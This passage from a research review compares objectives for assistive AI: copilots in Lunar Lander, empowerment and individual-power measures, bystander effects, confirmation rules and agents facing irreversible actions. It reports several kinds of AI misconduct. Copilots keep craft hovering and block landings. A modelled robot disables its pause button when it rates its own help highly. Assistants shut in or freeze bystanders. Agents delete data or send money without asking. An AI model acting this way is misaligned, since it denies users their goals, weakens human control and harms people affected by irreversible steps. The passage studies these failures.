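The copilot then runs the network to turn the blurred action into one an expert might have taken. The number a starts near 1 and falls as the copilot adds more noise. At a = 0.64, for instance, the blurred action is 0.8 times the pilot's action plus 0.6 times the noise.

The designer chooses how much noise to add to the pilot's action, from a ratio of 0 (the action goes through unchanged) to 1 (only noise is left, so the copilot acts without the pilot's input). In a simple test with one goal on the left and one on the right, a moderate ratio helped a clumsy pilot reach the left goal nearly every time. Near 1, the copilot ignored the pilot's action and went left and right equally often. In Lunar Lander, too, the success rate rose with the ratio up to a point and then fell.

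Yoneda (2024), in *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics*, counts a round as a "float" if the craft neither crashes nor flies off the screen but doesn't complete the task in time. This includes landers that sit in the wrong place as well as those that hover. The table gives the float rates in Lunar Lander. The rates for simulated pilots, at a ratio of 0.4, are what remains after subtracting successes and crashes.

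| Pilot | Floats without copilot | Floats with copilot |
|---|---|---|
| 17 people | 0% | 6.5% |
| Laggy | 2% | 15% |
| Noisy | 51% | 24% |
| Expert | 10% | 13% |
| No input | 0% | 54% |

For the laggy pilot, crashes fell by 67 percentage points, while successes rose by 54 points and floats by 13, so about one avoided crash in five became a float. That is a good trade if crashes do serious harm. Floats fell for the noisy pilot, which floated in half of its rounds without help and half as often with the copilot. Random thrusts, like an overcautious copilot, can evidently keep a lander off its target.

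The people in this study found the game very hard. They succeeded in 1.8% of rounds alone. With the copilot, they succeeded in 32.4%, crashed in 61.2% and floated in 6.5% (11 of 170 rounds). Crashing so often left them few rounds in which to float, so the low rate of floating is weak evidence of what a better copilot would do.

Yoneda also used a version of the game in which the goal is a point in mid-air. People never floated in this version, with or without the copilot. The laggy simulated pilot floated in about 13% of rounds with the copilot and in none without it, so reluctance to touch the ground can't fully explain the floating.

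### Stepping in only when every goal agrees

In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) suspected that the trouble with copilots like the diffusion copilot is that they alter every action, whether or not the pilot needs help. Their method, Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA), keeps the same kind of copilot but uses the pilot's action unless the copilot's is better for every goal the pilot might have.

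The method first needs an expert program that can see the goal and has learned to estimate the value Q of any action. At each step, the assistant takes the pilot's action and the copilot's suggestion and compares their values for each candidate goal in turn:

A = average over all goals of sign[Q(copilot's action) − Q(pilot's action)]

The sign is +1 when the copilot's action is better for that goal and −1 when it is worse. The copilot steps in only if A equals 1. Their version of Lunar Lander has nine possible landing sites. Suppose the pilot steers left and the copilot would steer right. If steering right is better for seven sites and worse for two, A is (7 − 2) ÷ 9, or about 0.56, and the pilot's action goes through. If the craft is about to flip over, a corrective thrust is better for all nine sites, and the copilot takes over for that step.

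This rule should prevent most hovering. When a pilot descends over one of the sites, a suggestion to stay in the air would be worse for landing there, so A would be below 1. The copilot can still make the touchdown gentler, because a softer landing is better wherever the pilot wants to land. In practice, the copilot intervened mostly at the start of a round, when the game gives the craft a random push, and again near the ground.

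Eight people with no previous experience flew 90 rounds in each of three conditions, without knowing which one they were in. A round lasted at most 30 seconds. The always-on copilot used a noise ratio of 0.2.

| Outcome | Person alone | Always-on copilot | IDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed at the site | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
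| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0% |

The always-on copilot ran out of time in about 99 of 720 rounds, compared with one of 720 for IDA. McMahan and colleagues report that the always-on copilot frequently prevented any landing, but they don't analyse why. It had learned from landings at nine sites without information about which one was the target, so corrections towards different sites could well have kept the craft drifting between them.

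IDA crashed more than twice as often as the always-on copilot. It doesn't correct a pilot's mistake that happens to suit one of the nine sites, and some of those mistakes presumably cause crashes.

After each condition, participants rated from 1 to 5 how easy the task was, how much in control they felt, and how much their inputs affected the craft's path. They rated IDA above the always-on copilot on all three (p < 0.01), and about the same as flying alone on the effect of their inputs. Participants in Du and colleagues' study gave less clear answers about control, though that study compared two always-on copilots.

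In a second task, McMahan and colleagues had simulated pilots move a two-jointed arm to targets that could appear anywhere within reach. An expert pilot hit 18.8 targets a minute alone, just as many with IDA, and none with the always-on copilot. The researchers suggest that the copilot couldn't infer the target's exact position from the pilot's actions. This task has no lander or terminal state, but the result is the same as hovering because the arm keeps moving and never finishes the task.

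IDA doesn't remove the problem for every pilot. When it flew Lunar Lander with a noisy simulated pilot, 83% of rounds succeeded and 3.3% ended in a crash. Nearly 14% ended in neither success nor a crash, compared with 3% when that pilot flew alone. McMahan and colleagues prove that IDA does no worse than the pilot alone if the pilot is nearly perfect, and no worse than the copilot if the pilot is terrible. For everyone in between, the guarantee subtracts a term containing the factor [g ÷ (1 − g)]², where g is the discount factor. This factor is 9,801 when g is 0.99, so the theorem guarantees little for an average pilot.

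The rule also depends on the list of goals. Suppose the pilot wants to set the craft down on a flat spot that isn't one of the nine sites. Landing there is a poor move for reaching any site on the list, so a suggestion to stay in the air can be better for all nine, and the copilot would then keep the craft up even without a bonus for options in its reward. McMahan and colleagues tried to do without a list in the arm task by treating the places the arm could reach next as the possible goals. A noisy pilot then hit 2.9 targets a minute, compared with 3.3 when the assistant had the true set of goals and 1.6 when the pilot worked alone.

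## Whether more options mean more goals reached

The case for widening a person's options rests on the assumption that someone who can bring about more outcomes will also get more of what they want. This fails for landing, which ends the game, but it can also fail when nothing ends. Seeing how requires separate measures of how well a person can reach their goals and how many outcomes they can bring about, so that the two can be compared.

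### Capability and individual power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a measure based on goals. Their assistant has a list of goals the person might have and a model of how the person would pursue each one, but it never estimates which goal the person actually has. A goal is a set of states, such as every state in which the lander rests between the flags.

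A person's capability for a goal g is the discounted probability that they would attain g if they pursued it:

- C(s, g) = 1 if the current state s is already in g
- C(s, g) = 0 if s is a terminal state outside g
- C(s, g) = γ × expected value of C(s′, g) otherwise

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a goal the person is certain to reach in three steps has a capability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. If they reach it in three steps half the time and otherwise never, the capability is half that.

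Individual power adds up the capabilities over all goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

Without discounting, someone who can choose for certain among k goals has log₂ k bits. Because of the logarithm, the bits from independent choices add, so a person who can pick one of four rooms and one of two meals has 2 + 1 = 3 bits.

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much the measure favours reliable attainment. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of axioms, one of which requires power to increase when capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. ζ must therefore be greater than 1. For example, with four possible goals, one person might have a 50% chance of attaining whichever they pursue, while another is certain to attain two and can't attain the others. With ζ = 1, both have log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. With ζ = 2, the first person has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0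 bits and the second still has 1.

Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, mainly for reasons of symmetry. A person who can choose freely among four outcomes has 2 bits. If chance picks one of the four whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) × 2 bits, which is −2 bits when ζ is 2. So full control by the person and full control by chance are equally far from zero. This symmetry is tidy, but it gives little reason to think people would want that exponent.

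When the exponent ζ is above 1, individual power can also be higher even though the chance of success is lower. If all N goals are equally likely, a person's average chance of success is 2^I ÷ N at ζ = 1, but not at higher values. Suppose an assistant can give someone a 60% chance at each of three goals, or make one goal certain and leave the other two at 30%. The average chance of success is 60% in the first case and about 53% in the second. With ζ = 2, the squared chances add up to 1.08 and 1.18, so individual power is higher in the second case, although the person succeeds less often.

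If every cell in the five-cell corridor is a possible goal, with γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, individual power is 1.98 bits in the middle cell and 1.78 bits at the end. It falls as the person moves toward cell 5, as two-step empowerment does, but by less. If the door of cell 5 locks behind the person, both measures are zero there. Basing the measure on goals is therefore not enough to make an assistant let someone finish.

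The measures differ more in how they treat mistakes. When the two-button lift goes the wrong way 11% of the time, empowerment is 0.5 bits, and individual power with ζ = 1 is log₂(2 × 0.89), or 0.83 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that in one-step choices like this, where every outcome is a goal and the person never errs, individual power at ζ = 1 is never below empowerment. But if the person also presses the wrong button 30% of the time, they reach the floor they want in about 66% of trips, and individual power falls to 0.39 bits. Empowerment stays at 0.5 bits because it measures how much information the buttons could transmit, not how well this person uses them.

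### A floor and a ceiling

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through a quantity they call goal revelation. It is the mutual information between a person's goal and the path that follows, in other words how much an observer of the whole episode learns about which goal the person had. With four equally likely goals, it can't exceed 2 bits. Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

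floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence the person actually exerts ≤ empowerment

Empowerment is the upper bound because it is the maximum over every way of acting, including the way the person actually acts.

The assistant doesn't know the person's goal, so the goal can affect the path only through the person's actions. Goal revelation, the information the path carries about the goal, therefore can't exceed the influence the person actually exerts. The two are equal when the goal fully determines how the person acts. If someone acts partly at random, some of their influence on the path has nothing to do with their goal.

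For the floor, imagine an observer who guesses the goal by checking which one the person attained. If people usually attain what they pursue, this guess is usually right. A standard result called Fano's inequality then limits how uncertain the observer can still be. With N equally likely goals, the floor is

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e × log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^I ÷ N

Here e is the highest error rate the observer could have, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If e is higher than the error rate of random guessing, the floor is zero. For four goals with a capability of 0.9 each and ζ = 1, e is 0.1 and the floor is 1.37 bits. If every capability is 1, the floor is 2 bits, the maximum.

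The observer's trick works only if no path counts as reaching two goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ensure this by counting only the first goal reached, so a person who passes through another goal on the way to their own counts as having failed. The resulting lower bound is still valid, but lower than it might be.

The theorem supports part of the case for widening options. Anyone who can reliably attain whichever of N goals they pick must have at least log₂ N bits of empowerment, so an assistant that takes away enough options must also take away goals. But the inequalities run in one direction only. A person can have a great deal of empowerment and no capability at all, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show with two examples. (Claude, a language model, did the derivations and wrote the code under the direction of one of the researchers, so it helps that the examples are small enough to check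 by hand.)

### Seven useless switches

A person stands in a hall with four rooms and wants to enter one of them. The hall also has a board of seven switches, which have no effect on anything else. The person has three steps, and at each step they can head for a room, flip a switch or wait. The assistant chooses between two settings. In one, the switches work but the way to every room is blocked. In the other, the switches are frozen but the person can enter any room, and once inside they stay there.

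With working switches, the person has eight distinguishable moves at each of three steps (seven flips and doing nothing), so there are 8³ = 512 paths. With open rooms, they can enter one of four rooms at one of the three steps, or never enter one, so there are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 paths.

| | Switches work | Rooms open |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable paths | 512 | 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
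| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Capability for each room | 0 | 1 |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the switches by a margin of 5.3 bits and leave the person standing in the hall.

The same result holds if one counts only end points instead of paths, as in the original definition of empowerment. After three steps, the board has 64 possible settings (6 bits), while the person with open rooms can end in five places (2.32 bits). A longer horizon helped in the corridor, but here it widens the gap. With ten steps, the switches score 30 bits and the rooms about 5.4.

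Effective empowerment, the version Myers and colleagues use, works better here because it is calculated from what people actually do. A person who keeps trying to enter a blocked room has no influence on anything, so that setting scores zero and the assistant opens the rooms. But someone who finds every room blocked might well start playing with the switches, which would raise the useless setting's score. Some assistants also model the person's actions as random, for lack of a better model. By the same counting, the switches would then score about 7.9 bits and the rooms 3.3.

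### Swapped controls

In the other example, there are two goals and one control for each. When the controls work properly, the person reaches the goal they want 90% of the time. The other 10% of attempts fail, whichever goal they wanted. If someone swaps the wires and the person keeps using the controls as before, the person gets the wrong outcome 90% of the time and never the right one.

Goal revelation is 0.9 bits with or without the swap, because an observer who knows about the swap learns as much from a reliably wrong outcome as from a reliably right one. Empowerment doesn't change either, because the same outcomes are still available and the person's actions determine them equally well. But the capabilities fall from 0.9 to 0, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

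In real life, a person whose controls were swapped would notice and press the other one. Salge and Polani relied on this in arguing that a robot's responses to gestures need only be consistent. Their argument holds if mistakes do little harm and the person has time to learn, but not for a pilot whose left and right thrusters are swapped fifty metres above the ground.

A version of this problem arises in interface design. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, Reddy, Levine and Dragan pointed out in 2022 that randomly reassigning the keys does not change how much information the user's commands carry about the next state. Reddy and colleagues added a second term to their objective, assuming that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface. Scoring capability would detect the reassignment without that assumption, but the designer would have to supply a list of goals and a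 model of how the person pursues them.

### Fifty thousand random states

Both examples are deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each to see how the measures compare in ordinary conditions. In every state, the person chooses one of eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Every outcome is a possible goal, and the person takes the action most likely to produce the one they want.

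The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as they must if the proof is right. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Randomness in the outcomes accounted for most of what the path did not reveal. In a third of the states, two goals also required the same action, which makes them impossible to tell apart.

The researchers then checked which of the 50 states in each environment scored highest on each measure. The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Chance agreement would be 2%. When the top states differed, the difference was usually small. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

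The most important question for an assistant is whether empowerment and individual power agree. The simulation used ζ = 1, where the floor ranks these states exactly as individual power does. The rank correlation between empowerment and the floor was 0.58, so they put two randomly chosen states in the same order about 79% of the time. An assistant that raised empowerment in these environments would therefore usually make goals more attainable too, but in about one comparison in five it would prefer the state where the person's goals are less attainable.

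The simulation was close to a best case for empowerment, because every outcome was a possible goal, with nothing like the useless switches, and the person always knew what each action did. The agreement between empowerment and goal revelation also weakened as the environments got larger, from a rank correlation of 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. But it was stronger when actions had more predictable results, as the controls of most machines do. The simulation didn't test the exponent of 2 that Heitzig and Potham recommend.

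### When the reassuring theorem applies

The theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* guarantees a certain average reward for a given amount of effective empowerment, but its assumptions exclude cases like the switch board. Myers and colleagues treat the person's reward as a fixed budget of points divided at random among all states, with every division equally likely. The seven switches have 128 possible settings, and under this assumption the person is as likely to care about any one of them as about being in a particular room. The switches would then have some value, and blocking the rooms to keep the switches working may even be the right choice.

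The theorem also requires that every state can still be reached later, which isn't true once someone has entered a room they can't leave. Another assumption is that people tend to choose actions that actually serve their goals. Swapped controls conflict with this assumption unless the person has already worked out that the controls are swapped.

None of these papers measures how often real assistants meet such cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that human goals are few and coarse compared with the environments in which people pursue them. For example, people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. If they are right, an objective that counts everything a person could influence will mostly count things that don't matter to that person.

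But a flawed score does harm only if the assistant can act on it. In the gridworld with heavy blocks, the assistant could only change where the person was able to go, which was what they needed help with. A household robot that scored the position of every object could earn points by keeping all the cutlery within someone's reach, and might spend its time on that when they wanted help with the stairs.

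One way to find out is to watch whether people get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second floor under goal revelation from two numbers that a deployed system could log: how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and how many goals on the list a typical episode satisfies, intended or not. Suppose people succeed 80% of the time and a typical episode satisfies two of ten goals, so that chance alone would give 20%. The formula

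0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.8)

then gives a floor of 1.2 bits. This version works even when goals overlap. It still requires someone to record which goal the person was pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also advise against training an assistant on the number, because a system that earns rewards for a measurement tends to corrupt it. The success rate may be the more useful of the two statistics anyway, since the floor is also above zero for people who never get what they want.

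### Other people in the room

So far the only person affected has been the one the assistant works for. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adds a bystander, whom the assistant isn't trying to help, to gridworlds that also contain its user. Both people are simulated by programs that take the shortest path to a goal. They don't compete, because each gets a separate reward and they can stand on the goal square at the same time. However, they can't walk through each other or the boxes that the assistant moves.

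Yang and colleagues trained assistants on four objectives: an estimate of the user's empowerment, the variance stand-in from Du and colleagues, and discrete and entropic choice from Franzmeyer and colleagues. All four treated the user as someone who moves at random. The researchers tried them on four example grids in which the user starts out trapped:

- The assistant walks around the grid and can push or pull the boxes next to it.
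- It can push boxes but not pull them, so some moves are permanent.
- It has no body and can move any box on the grid.
- It can also freeze the bystander for four steps.

On every grid and with every objective, the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. In the first grid, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a narrow hallway, which shut the bystander in. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, and it could have pulled the box back afterwards, but neither would have raised its score. In the last grid, the assistant froze the bystander increasingly often as training went on, presumably because a moving bystander gets in the user's way and makes the results of the user's actions less predictable.

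Restricting the assistant to pushing made it less helpful to the user, but it still disempowered the bystander to a similar degree.

The researchers then made 110 variations of the first grid by moving the goals and the keys each person must collect first. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't push the box there. The walls, boxes and starting positions were the same every time, and the assistant's objective doesn't depend on the goals, so it probably made much the same move in nearly every variation. The result is therefore weak evidence of how common the harm is, but it does show that the harm doesn't come from a conflict between the two people's goals.

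Random layouts are better evidence of that. Yang and colleagues later revised the paper and retitled it *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the revised version reports that an assistant maximising one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of randomly generated environments. These layouts still weren't typical rooms, because the program that generated them placed boxes around the user and kept the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. The user therefore always needed freeing, while the bystander started with a clear path.

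Narrow passages seem to be the main cause of the bystander's loss. If the assistant controls a passage that only one person can use at a time, closing it can give the user more room and leave the bystander with less. The revised version adds a theorem that the bystander ends up worse off if they lose more from the assistant's trade-offs than they gain from everything else it does. This is nearly true by definition, but it does help designers know what to look for.

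The revised version also includes assistants that maximise the user's chance of reaching a goal, and these have no more reason than empowerment-maximising assistants to leave a hallway open for somebody else. The user may also care how the assistant affects other people. Yang and colleagues quote Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and studies assistive robots, as saying that people won't regularly use a device unless it makes the caregiver's life much easier.

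#### Counting everyone's options

The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This worked better than Yang and colleagues expected, as they had thought it would solve only part of the problem. Of the 106 variations where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward also went up.

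The user's reward fell significantly, although in the layout illustrated in the revised version, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how much the assistant owes to people it doesn't work for, a question Yang and colleagues leave open. They also doubt that the method would scale, because the assistant needs to know what every bystander can do.

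A plain sum can still sacrifice one person for another. Suppose that blocking a hallway would raise the user from 3 bits to 4 and lower the bystander from 1 bit to 0.5. The sum goes up from 4 to 4.5, so the assistant blocks the hallway. Heitzig and Potham propose a way of combining people's individual power that gives more weight to those who have little:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over everyone affected, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. With ξ = 1 and the same numbers taken as individual power, P falls from 0.68 to 0.38, so the assistant leaves the hallway open. The formula penalizes the loss of a person's last bit especially heavily. If two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1, no gain for one of them, however large, can offset reducing the other to zero. At ξ = 2, the same holds even if three other people gain.

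Heitzig and Potham have not tested the formula in experiments. The formula also treats everyone alike, so a hospital robot that followed it would give the nurse it assists no priority over a visitor in the corridor.

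## When the assistant should finish, ask or hand back control

Suppose a person orders a robot to wipe a disk. If the robot obeys, the person can't undo the wipe, but if it never obeys, they never get an empty disk. The robot can also ask whether they meant the order. The earlier calculation of when an assistant should wait dealt with one that doesn't know the goal, whereas Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that has received a clear order from someone who sometimes gives the wrong one.

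### How often to ask

In this example, the person wants the robot to do either A or B. Each time they give or confirm an order, they make a mistake with probability ε. The robot commits in advance to a number k, and acts once the person has given an order and confirmed it k − 1 times. If they fail to confirm, they start again with a new order. The game ends when the robot acts.

The person gives the right order and confirms it every time with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. They give the wrong order and mistakenly confirm it every time with probability εᵏ. In all other cases they start again. A round takes k steps and γ is the person's discount factor, so their capability for the goal they want is

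C(k) = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ ÷ (1 − γᵏ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ])

Take an error rate of 10% and a discount factor of 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, the capability is 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891. If it asks for one confirmation, a round ends well 81% of the time, ends badly 1% of the time and otherwise starts over. The capability is then 0.794 ÷ 0.824, or 0.964. With two confirmations it is 0.958. The first confirmation cuts the chance of ending up with the wrong action from 10% to about 1.2%. The second cuts it to about 0.1%, but that gain is too small to make up for the delay. So the robot should ask once. (Both goals have the same capability, so the number of confirmations that maximises it also maximises individual power, whatever the exponent ζ.)

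The best number of confirmations rises with the error rate at first and then falls again. These values come from the same formula, with the discount factor still at 0.99:

| Error rate | Obey at once | One confirmation | Two confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **0.985** | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| 10% | 0.891 | **0.964** | 0.958 |
| 30% | 0.693 | 0.816 | **0.856** |
| 48% | 0.515 | **0.519** | 0.499 |
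| 50% | **0.495** | 0.480 | 0.445 |

Someone who errs half the time gives no information by confirming, so asking only wastes time. The best k also depends on patience, γ. When γ is close to 1, the best k is roughly ln(1 − γ) ÷ ln ε. At an error rate ε of 10%, this gives 2 when γ is 0.99 and 3 when it is 0.999.

This robot doesn't get stuck the way the hovering copilot did, because capability depends on the robot's own behaviour. If the robot would never obey, the person's capability for A and B is zero. Du and colleagues' copilot, in contrast, earned points for places the pilot could reach in simulation, even while it was stopping the pilot from landing.

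Heitzig and Potham also argue informally that delay is good in itself because it leaves the decision with the person for longer. The formula doesn't support this, since it assumes a robot that considers only the person's power at the moment when it sets the rule. For a more patient robot, the value of delay depends on what the model counts after the decision. Their long-term objective adds a penalty at every step until the game ends, and the penalty is larger when people have less power. Taken literally, this can reward ending the game quickly. But if the game continued after the decision and the person had no power left in it, the robot would have a reason to put off obeying.

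According to Heitzig and Potham, an assistant that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask for confirmation. Someone who can order A or B has 1 bit of empowerment with or without a confirmation step, because the measure doesn't account for how often the person makes mistakes. If the assistant also discounted the future, as Myers and colleagues do, it would obey right away.

That conclusion depends on where in the model the designer puts the mistakes. If the designer treats them as noise between what the person means and what the robot receives, an error rate of 10% leaves 0.53 bits of empowerment, and one confirmation raises this to about 0.90 bits. An assistant that maximised this version of empowerment would also have a reason to ask.

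### Menus, promises and a pause button

An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as long a menu as it could. Heitzig and Potham's robot stops earlier, because people in their model make more mistakes with long menus. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the item they want as any particular other item. From a menu of 5 they get what they want 20 times in 24, or 83% of the time. From a menu of 19 it is 20 times in 38, or 53%. Individual power is highest when the number of items is about

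(eᵝ − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1)

where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want (eᵝ is 20 in this example). With the recommended ζ of 2, the best menu therefore has 19 items. This is an odd recommendation, since the person gets the wrong item almost half the time. It isn't peculiar to these numbers either. For any fairly reliable person, the chance of getting the right item from the "best" menu is about (ζ − 1) ÷ ζ, so ζ would have to be around 10 for the person to succeed 90% of the time.

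Commitments help because people plan better when they know what the robot will do. Heitzig and Potham prove this for a perfectly rational person who believes the robot's binding promises and doesn't care about the promises as such. The robot never loses by committing to what it would have done anyway, and it usually gains. For example, a robot arm could commit to letting go whenever its user pulls back twice. Nobody could take in a complete description of a robot's behaviour, so Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot with a few buttons, each labelled with one course of action. The robot chooses the labels so that at least one button serves each of the person's possible goals reasonably well, and the person chooses which button to press. They say an empowerment maximiser would have no reason to make commitments because it doesn't model what people believe.

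A pause button lets the person take back control completely. In another of their examples, a working pause button adds one bit to the person's power, but the person loses the robot's help while it is paused. The robot usually leaves the pause button working and disables a second button that would destroy the robot. In one numerical case, where the robot's help raises the person's power from 90 bits to 100, it leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. An objective designed to protect people's power can thus lead the robot to refuse to hand back control, if the robot's model puts a high enough value on its help.

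Heitzig and Potham prove these results for what they call toy models, each with one person and a handful of possible moves. They leave experiments to a later paper.

### A code assistant that stops at the next choice

The code assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained hands over to the programmer where the text stops being predictable. Training requires only finished programs, without any ratings from people. Ellis and colleagues pick a random position in a program, and a language model calculates how probable the text that actually follows is, given the text so far. The assistant then learns to produce the longest continuation for which

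−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η

which means that the probability of the whole continuation must be above 2^(−η).

Suppose the next eight tokens (words or pieces of words) have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.6, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The first three have a joint probability of 0.92, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.55. When η is 0.32, the lower limit on the joint probability is about 0.80, so the continuation ends after three tokens. When η is 4, the limit is about 0.06, so the continuation ends after seven.

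The link to empowerment is an inequality. The next token can't carry more information about the rest of the program than the token's own entropy:

I(next token; later text) ≤ H(next token)

The negative log of the token's probability is a one-sample estimate of that entropy, and Ellis and colleagues describe the estimate as rough. An easily predicted token therefore carries little influence, but a token that is hard to predict can also make no difference. For example, the assistant may stop before a variable name when any name would do, leaving the programmer a few extra keystrokes to type.

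In the simulated tests, a larger language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. It could add up to ten tokens after each suggestion, for at most 50 rounds. Ellis and colleagues set η to 0.32 and compared their assistant with untrained assistants and with assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. The table shows the share of problems solved with their assistant and with the best alternative. It also shows how often the simulated programmer accepted suggestions from their assistant and from an untrained one limited to ten tokens.

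| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Solved, their method | Solved, best rival | Accepted, their method | Accepted, ten-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 67.0% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 63.0% | 58.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% | 31.7% | 53.7% |
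| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% | 48.8% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 59.7% |

Their method solved the most problems in every row, though its lead in the fifth was only about one standard error. When Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer, it accepted fewer suggestions from their method than from the assistant with the ten-token limit. The results include no simulated programmer working alone, so they show how the assistants compare but not how much any of them helped.

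Eighteen people then each tried one of two Python problems, working alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither they nor the researcher knew the order of the assistants. The comparison assistant was the untrained Llama-3.1-8B with a limit of 20 tokens.

| | Their method | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
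| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the new assistant more than its rival (p = 0.015). A smaller majority, 61%, preferred it on relevance, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.24). People rejected or ignored more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. The rates imply that they accepted slightly more suggestions from the rival, about 21 per person compared with 17, yet still liked it less. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from fewer interruptions and less to clean up. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether participants solved more problems with the new assistant.

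For this study they set η to 4 because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. A 20-token suggestion could then pass with an average probability of about 87% per token, compared with 99% in the simulations. People apparently wanted the assistant to keep writing well after the text stopped being obvious.

### Predictable text and decisions worth keeping

People don't always want to delegate text that is predictable. Suppose 95% of similar programs delete their temporary files at the end, but one programmer needs those files to find a bug. The line that deletes them easily passes a limit of 80%. The rule depends only on how likely the line is, but an assistant also needs to account for the harm a wrong guess would do to the programmer before it commits. The model that judged predictability in Ellis and colleagues' experiments was also given only the code so far, not the problem the programmer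 was trying to solve.

In an editor this does little harm, because the programmer in effect has to confirm each suggestion and can still delete it afterwards. Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to agents that notice when a person's action is predictable and take it automatically. The person would then lose the chance to reject the action first.

Some evidence suggests that people draw the line elsewhere. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students who used a general-purpose agent for several tasks. The task framed as having the highest stakes scored like the low-stakes ones. Students trusted the agent less and wanted more confirmation in a different task, apparently because its effects were irreversible and visible to other people. The tasks differed in several ways at once, so the study doesn't show which difference mattered. But a sender may want to read an email before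 it goes out even when its content is entirely predictable.

### Whether agents stop before irreversible steps

Language-model agents now cancel bookings, delete folders and move money for people, and some are designed to pause before actions that might be irreversible. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system whose developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is labelled "always", so the user has to approve it. Scrolling is labelled "never", so the agent does it without asking. Clicking a button is labelled "maybe", so a language model decides whether to ask the user.

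Without such a guard, agents may proceed when they should ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes cases in which models carried out a mass deletion, a bank transfer or a public broadcast without asking for confirmation. In the bank case, all three models checked the balance and then sent the money. These are selected failures, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, measured how often agents took an irreversible action. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations match the name. The researchers changed only what the search tool returned. They tested 36 earlier agents on 16 tasks like this one, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra on some of the conditions. The table shows the results.

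| What the search returns | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The first match only | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first match and a note that more may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

With a single matching record, the earlier agents acted 80% of the time, so the note made almost no difference to them. Many of them acted even when they could report, if asked separately, that there were two matches. The newest models always opened the second record when the search counted it, and then held off. (Each task was a single turn, so the study measured whether agents stopped, not how well they asked.)

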